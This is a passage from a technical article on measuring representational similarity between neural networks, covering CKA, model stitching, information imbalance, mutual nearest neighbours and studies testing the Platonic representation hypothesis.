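S = (sum of the singular values of YᵀX)² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²),

while the numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values. Both scores therefore start from the covariances between the two layers' neurons. In the earlier example with two correlated pairs of neurons, S is 0.80 when the strongly correlated pair has the high variance and 0.01 when it has the low variance. CKA gives 0.81 and 0.01. Neither score would detect a relationship that only a nonlinear map can recover.

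A proof does exist for the link, mentioned earlier, between CKA and the agreement of linear readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a target z that assigns one number to each of M inputs. They choose readout weights w for layer X to maximize

zᵀXw/M − ½ wᵀGw,

where G sets the penalty on the weights, and do the same for layer Y. The inner product of the two readouts shows how far they agree about the target. If G penalizes only the size of the weights, each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. Averaging the agreement over random targets, in which the values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and then normalizing gives exactly linear CKA. If G instead penalizes the size of the output, the decoder can compensate for neurons with low variance,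 and for layers of equal width the result is the mean squared CCA.

Agreement between readouts is different from how much information one layer gives about the other. Most random targets also don't resemble any task that people would set. Harvey and colleagues also show how to compute the agreement for the best and worst possible targets, and they suggest choosing the targets in advance when the purpose of a comparison is known. They prove that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalized representations guarantees similar readouts on average. But readouts can be similar on average even when the distance is large, if the differences between the representations are spread over many dimensions.

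*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects geometry to stitching more directly by using the alignment between two kernels to bound the prediction error after stitching.

### Does similar content mean similar behaviour?

In the experiments by Almudévar and Ortega, the more similar two representations were, the more likely the stitched network was to keep over 95% of the second network's accuracy. This probability approached 1 as the reconstruction score did. But many pairs with low reconstruction scores also stitched well. This fits the theory that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary, since a classifier needs only the information about its classes.

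Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that two networks can be stitched together even when they use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits, giving each digit class its own colour. One network had learned to classify by colour alone and another by shape alone. At every layer they tried, stitching the first into the second gave higher accuracy than the second had on its own. They then removed the digits and passed plain coloured images through a colour network stitched into a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. Stitching worked even with random noise, provided the noise formed ten clusters.

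The result is compatible with the theory, because a layer with one cluster per class holds all the information about the label, whichever features produced the clusters. But it shows that stitching can succeed even when two networks have learned different features, contrary to a common interpretation. The equivalence also holds only for the data used in the test. If colours and digits varied independently, a network that had learned only colour could not supply the digit. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a stitcher can even exploit patterns that neither network had encountered. It proposes a stricter form of stitching that accounts for which input changes each network is insensitive to, and reports that this greatly reduces the problem.

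Stitching tests accuracy, but even a closer match between outputs need not make representations similar, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* The proof covers models that score each label by the inner product of the last layer's activations with a weight vector for that label, as most classifiers and language models do. Under a mild condition, two such models with exactly the same output probabilities must have last layers that differ only by an invertible linear map and a constant shift. This guarantee does not hold if the probabilities are only nearly the same.

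To see why, suppose a small classifier's last layer has two neurons, and the activations for cats, dogs, cars and trucks point east, north, west and south. Each label's weight vector points the same way as its activations. A second classifier is identical except that dogs and cars have swapped places, in both activations and weights. Both classifiers give the correct label the same probability and differ only in how they divide the rest among the other labels. For a cat, the first gives "car" the lowest probability and the second gives "dog" the lowest.

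Making the weight vectors longer shrinks the remaining difference. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, falls from 0.12 nats at length 1 to below 0.0005 nats at length 10. The activations do not change, and linear CKA between the classifiers is 0.5 in both cases. In the constructions by Nielsen and colleagues, the mean canonical correlation can be close to zero. They also found networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well but had dissimilar representations, apparently for the same reason.

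"Dissimilar" here means far from linearly related. In the four-label example, each classifier's activations determine the other's, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits and the NMI is 1. The proof shows that representations with different geometry can produce nearly identical outputs, but it doesn't show that representations with different information can. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between outputs that compares log-probabilities, so differences between very unlikely labels still count. If two models are close by this distance, their representations must be nearly linearly related. On artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

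The study of cooperating language models by Potter and colleagues also reports mutual information, but between texts rather than layers. In the four writing tasks, each model first brainstormed alone, then wrote one text from its own ideas (the solo text) and another from both models' combined ideas (the joint text). To estimate the mutual information between these texts, Potter and colleagues used a separate language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to measure the total cross-entropy of the joint text, first on its own and then with the solo text placed before it. The estimate is the difference between the two measurements, which makes it close to usable information with a single fixed predictor.

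Pairs of models with higher CKA had higher mutual information in all four tasks, most clearly in haiku writing. The joint text from these pairs was more predictable from what the model had written alone, which Potter and colleagues interpret as less novelty. The result held when they used another version of Llama to score the texts and when they left out pairs that included a Llama model. CKA also remained a significant predictor after they controlled for whether the two models were identical, belonged to the same family, shared a tokenizer or differed in size.

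The link with behaviour was weaker in a game where two players repeatedly chose numbers, trying to get close to two-thirds of their average. CKA no longer predicted the players' scores once the analysis accounted for how far apart their choices were, though it still did in two games about sharing money. Across the study, similarity between the models' early layers had the strongest association with both cooperation and novelty. Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared basic understanding of words and their meanings may be what matters.

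## Can nearest neighbours show which of two layers holds more information?

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two layers contains the other's information. The two conditional entropies can show this unless both layers give every input its own activations, in which case both entropies are zero. Usable information can still differ by direction, but measuring it requires choosing a family of predictors and training them. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, proposed information imbalance, a directed measure that needs no training. It tests whether inputs close together in one layer are also close in the other.

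### Ranks in both directions

Take one input and sort the others by their distance from it in layer B. The closest has rank 0, the next has rank 1, and the farthest has rank N − 2 if there are N inputs. To measure how well layer A predicts layer B, find each input's nearest neighbour in A and look up that neighbour's rank in B. The information imbalance is the scaled sum of these ranks:

Δ(A→B) = 2/(N(N − 2)) · Σᵢ (rank in B of input i's nearest neighbour in A).

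If every input has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, Δ is 0. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is (N − 2)/2 and Δ averages 1. Low values therefore mean good prediction, the reverse of a similarity score. This version of the formula comes from *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025). Glielmo and colleagues count ranks from 1, so their lowest possible Δ is 2/N.

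Suppose layers A and B have one unit each. A's activation is a signed number, and B's is the same number without its sign.

| Input | A | B | Nearest in A | Its rank in B | Nearest in B | Its rank in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 7 | input 2 | 3 | input 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | input 3 | 0 | input 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | input 2 | 0 | input 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | input 5 | 1 | input 1 | 4 |
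| 5 | 9 | 9 | input 4 | 1 | input 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 15 | input 5 | 0 | input 5 | 0 |

The ranks in B add up to 5 and those in A to 10, so Δ(A→B) = 2 × 5/(6 × 4) = 0.42 and Δ(B→A) = 0.83. As expected, A predicts B better than B predicts A, because B lacks the sign. Most of the difference comes from inputs 4 and 5, whose nearest neighbour in B is the input farthest from them in A. Mutual information does not show this asymmetry. Within each layer, all six values are different, so on this dataset each layer determines the other, and they share log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits.

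The two imbalances together distinguish four cases, which Glielmo and colleagues illustrate with Gaussian data. They first used three coordinates, with the spread along z a tenth of the spread along x and y. Distances based on all three coordinates and distances based on x and y alone predicted each other almost perfectly, so they were equivalent. All three coordinates predicted x much better than x predicted them, so they contained the information in x. Neither x nor y predicted the other. For the fourth case, they used four coordinates with equal spread and compared two sets of three coordinates that shared two. These sets predicted each other partially and equally well.

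### The link to mutual information

The distance between two randomly chosen inputs is a random variable in each layer, so the distances in two layers have a mutual information. Replacing each distance with its rank does not change this mutual information, because the rank only re-encodes the distance. Dividing the rank by N gives the fraction of inputs that are closer, c_A in one layer and c_B in the other. Statisticians call the joint distribution of c_A and c_B a copula. Mutual information depends only on the copula (*Asymmetric predictability in causal discovery*, 2022).

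This mutual information is still symmetric. Del Tatto and colleagues (2024) made it directed by including only pairs of inputs that are close in A. Their restricted mutual information is

I^ε(A→B) = −∫₀^ε H(c_B | c_A = c) dc,

where ε is the fraction of closest inputs to include. If closeness in A reveals nothing about B, then c_B is uniform between 0 and 1 and its entropy H is zero. The more closeness in A narrows down c_B, the more negative H becomes. Dividing I^ε by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives a quantity we can call J(A→B). It is the information, in nats, that being nearest neighbours in A gives about the rank in B.

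With enough inputs, J sets a lower limit on the information imbalance:

Δ(A→B) ≥ 2e^(−J−1).

This is because Δ is twice the average of c_B over nearest neighbours in A. Among all distributions of a positive quantity with a given average, the exponential has the highest entropy, 1 + ln(average). Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ ln(2/Δ) − 1. An imbalance of 0.1 therefore guarantees at least 2.0 nats and an imbalance of 0.5 at least 0.39, but there is no guarantee above 0.74. A high imbalance does not show that information is absent. For instance, nearest neighbours in A might always be far apart in B, which would be informative but would make Δ large.

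Umar and colleagues calculated J for two one-unit layers with jointly Gaussian activations and correlation ρ:

J = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ².

For a correlation of 0.9, this is 0.43 nats, about half of the 0.83 nats that the activations themselves share. They also found that the gap between Δ and its lower limit narrows as the correlation approaches 1, so the imbalance is most informative about J when the layers are closely related.

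### What the neighbourhoods leave out

Unlike mutual information, information imbalance depends on geometry. Rotating a layer or multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves the ranks unchanged, but stretching it unevenly or applying a nonlinear code can change which inputs are nearest. In the earlier four-input example, networks A and B share all 2 bits, yet no input has a nearest neighbour in A that is also a nearest neighbour in B. With unlimited data, a smooth invertible code would not matter, because inputs that are extremely close stay extremely close. But with limited data, even the nearest neighbour in a wide layer is usually far away, so the code can still matter.

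A layer can therefore contain all the information in another layer without predicting that layer's neighbourhoods well. Suppose A has 100 independent Gaussian neurons and B is a copy of one of them. With 10,000 inputs, an input and its nearest neighbour in A still differ on that neuron by about three-quarters as much as two random inputs do. I estimate from this that Δ(A→B) is about 0.8 and Δ(B→A) about 0.95. The order is correct, but a reader couldn't tell from either value that A determines B exactly.

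Low values can also come from coarse agreement. Suppose two layers, A and B, sort the inputs into the same ten equal, well-separated clusters, one per class, and share nothing else. An input's nearest neighbour in A belongs to the same class, so in B that neighbour is somewhere among the closest tenth of the inputs. Δ is then 0.1 in both directions, and J is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, which is exactly the information in the class. Two layers that share much more detail, but less reliably, could give the same value.

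### Where translations have similar neighbours

In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues used information imbalance to find the layers where a language model represents meaning. They ran English sentences from novels and their translations separately through DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Each row of the first matrix represented an English sentence, and the same row of the second matrix represented its translation. If a layer mainly represents meaning, English sentences that are close together should have translations that are close together too.

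For English and Italian, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers. Spanish, Dutch, German and French gave almost the same profile across layers. The Hungarian profile had the same shape but higher values. Across a larger set of languages, those with more online content tended to reach a lower minimum, although the researchers caution that this does not establish a cause. When they shuffled the translations, the imbalance was close to 1 in every layer.

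The result depended on how sentences were represented. The activations of several tokens (the words or word pieces that the model processes) predicted the translation much better than those of the last token alone, which suggests that the meaning is spread over many tokens. Averaging the activations worked better than joining them into one long vector, probably because the long vector preserves the order of the tokens, which differs between languages. The later comparisons therefore used the average activations of the last 20 tokens.

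In the central layers, English and the other languages predicted each other about equally well. In the late layers, English predicted the translations better than they predicted English, while in the very first layers the translations were slightly better predictors. Acevedo and colleagues also gave the same English text to DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The two models predicted each other equally well up to about halfway through, after which DeepSeek-V3 was by far the better predictor.

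The better predictor does not necessarily hold more information, as another of their results shows. Late layers generally predicted early ones better than early layers predicted late ones. Yet by the data processing inequality, the complete activations of a late layer cannot contain more information about the sentence than those of an early one. Late layers' neighbourhoods are better predictors perhaps because less unrelated detail affects the distances.

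### Images, captions and the steps of vision models

The layers with the most shared meaning are near the middle of some models and near the end of others. Acevedo and colleagues paired different photographs of the same kind of object and compared their representations in each of two vision models. In DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images, the imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 near the last layer. In iGPT, which learns to predict the next pixel, it fell to a minimum of about 0.65 at 42% of the depth, then rose to about 0.85 by the end. A plausible explanation is that iGPT's last layers have to represent details of individual pixels again, while DINOv2's last layer is meant for use in other tasks.

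The same layers also best matched written captions. Acevedo and colleagues joined each photograph's five captions into one text, then compared the image representations with the text representations from a layer about 60% of the way through DeepSeek-V3.

| Models | Lowest imbalance, text → image | Lowest imbalance, image → text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and iGPT | 0.40 | 0.60 |

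CLIP, a pair of smaller networks trained together to match images with text, scored about 0.25. Some of the captions were too long for CLIP, but even on those that fitted it did worse than DeepSeek-V3 and DINOv2, scoring 0.18 compared with their 0.11. Two networks can therefore have similar neighbourhoods without being trained to match. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since iGPT was the largest of the vision models and matched the captions least well.

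In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) asked whether vision models go through similar intermediate steps. They used 10,000 images to compare the layers of three Transformers (iGPT, DINOv2 and the classifier ViT) and one convolutional classifier, ConvNeXt. Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best. The exception was iGPT, whose layers were so alike that another model's layer predicted all of them about equally well.

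The last layers of DINOv2 were hard to predict from the other models, with imbalances above 0.4 and as high as 0.92 from an early iGPT layer. In the other direction, a late DINOv2 layer predicted iGPT with an imbalance of 0.6 or less. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that DINOv2 holds more information in its late layers. As with the language models, this conclusion needs qualifying. An early iGPT layer probably still contains most of what is in iGPT's reduced version of the picture, but it predicts DINOv2 badly because its neighbourhoods reflect other properties.

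Mahaut and Baroni grouped 900 images by edge density, colour warmth and texture, and counted how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% did, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. The share fell considerably in the late layers of the two classifiers but stayed high in DINOv2 and iGPT. This supports the narrower conclusion that late DINOv2 layers still organize images partly by simple visual features, while the classifiers' late layers largely do not.

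How closely two models agree also depends on the images. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared three vision Transformers with VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and averaged the imbalances in the two directions. On random black and white pixels, no two models predicted each other. On simple artificial textures, the Transformers agreed with one another but hardly at all with VGG-19. The average imbalance between VGG-19 and the Transformers fell to about 0.5 on photographs of textures and 0.25 on photographs of objects. A comparison using only photographs of objects would have missed the difference between the architectures.

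### Mutual nearest neighbours and the Platonic representation hypothesis

A simpler measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, counts how many neighbours two layers have in common. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours in A and its k nearest neighbours in B. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both sets:

mKNN(A,B) = (1/kN) Σᵢ |neighbours of i in A ∩ neighbours of i in B|.

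This score is symmetric, so it can't show which layer predicts the other better. For unrelated layers, it averages k/(N − 1), regardless of their width.

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) used nearest neighbours to compare 24 language models on 2,048 texts from the web. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of these neighbours had little in common except an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. For the same text, layer 30 of the Llama model shared no neighbours with its layer 10, but shared six with layer 40 of the Gemma model. In every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths shared significantly more neighbours than layers at different depths.

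Mutual k-nearest neighbours is strict. With k = 10, a neighbour that drops from tenth to eleventh place no longer counts, while the information imbalance changes little. In Acevedo's translation study, the neighbour overlap was highest in the same central layers where the imbalance was lowest, but it peaked at only about 0.4, even with averaged tokens.

Huh and colleagues (2024) relied partly on this measure when they proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that separately trained networks converge on one statistical model of reality. They argued that networks converge more as they become larger and more capable, even across vision and language models. Their evidence was that better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, when measured with both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours.

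Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison in February 2026 with the shuffling correction described earlier. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their texts, and took the highest score over all pairs of layers for each pair of models. To correct a score s, they set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed at most 5% of the time, then calculated

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

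If a raw score is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20. Each shuffle used the same new order for every layer of a model. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth both inflate uncorrected CKA scores, so larger models can seem to converge even if they don't.

The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' performance. CKNNA is a version of CKA that considers only nearest neighbours.

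| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend in SVCCA also disappeared. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which compares the distances between close inputs, showed no similarity after the correction. The models therefore increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. In a further test with video models, neighbour agreement again increased with the size of the language model, but only for the larger video models.

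Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. They don't claim to have disproved global convergence. A corrected score of zero means only that the similarity was no greater than shuffled data might produce with 1,024 inputs, and a larger sample might reveal more. Shared neighbours may also reflect fairly coarse agreement. If two models sorted the 1,024 inputs into the same 20 equal topics and agreed on nothing else, about 20% of their ten nearest neighbours would match.

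### How noise and training data affect alignment

Even networks with the same design can differ greatly in how well they predict each other. Umar and colleagues trained ten copies of each network from different random starting weights, with some of the training labels replaced by random ones, and repeated this for different widths. They used networks with one hidden layer for handwritten digits and convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. As such networks get wider, the test error typically falls, rises near the width at which they can just fit all the training data (the interpolation threshold), and then falls again. The information imbalance between the copies' hidden layers followed the same pattern.

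In very wide networks, the imbalance between hidden layers approached zero with both clean and noisy labels. The output scores, however, became equivalent across copies only with clean labels. With noisy labels, they still differed even in the widest networks. Comparing only the last hidden layers would therefore not have revealed the clear disagreement one layer later.

The direction of the imbalance also matched a difference in classification accuracy. Umar and colleagues compared networks trained entirely on random labels with networks whose hidden weights they had left random. In the larger networks, the untrained hidden layers predicted the trained ones better than the reverse. Classifiers also recognized digits more accurately from the untrained layers than from the trained ones.

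*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, which Umar and Laio published in May 2026, examines the amount of training data as well as the noise. It measures alignment by J, the information that neighbours in one layer give about ranks in the other, because J has an exact formula for simple linear networks. In the main experiment, a fixed linear rule with added noise generated the training data, and two linear networks with one hidden layer each learned from separate samples. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and let SNR be the variance of the rule's weights divided by the variance of the noise. The two hidden layers then behave like one-unit Gaussian layers with correlation

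ρ = SNR/(SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = α · SNR/(SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With an SNR of 5, the correlation is 0.36 when α is 0.5, falls to 0 as α approaches 1, and rises to 0.83 when α is 2 and 0.98 when α is 10. By the earlier formula for J, the last two correlations correspond to 0.25 and 1.09 nats. More training data can therefore make two networks less alike before it makes them more alike. The correlation is lowest at the interpolation threshold, where the networks have just enough freedom to fit the noise in their own samples exactly. Less noise increases the alignment on both sides of this threshold.

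The formula assumes that the inputs in both samples vary along the same directions and that training starts from small weights, but simulations agreed with it. Networks with ReLU units showed a similar dip, though their alignment did not fall to zero. Convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with random labels in place of added noise, also showed a dip. A low similarity score between two networks may therefore reflect noisy data or the sample size rather than a difference in what their designs can learn.

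Alignment was also a poor guide to performance. When α was above 1, linear networks trained at different noise levels had the same test error but different alignment. With very little training data, the more closely aligned networks had the higher error. Umar and Laio also compared a linear network with a ReLU network trained on the same data. The linear network had the lower test error at almost every sample size, as expected because a linear rule generated the data. However, the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted the linear network's hidden layer better than the linear network's predicted the ReLU network's.
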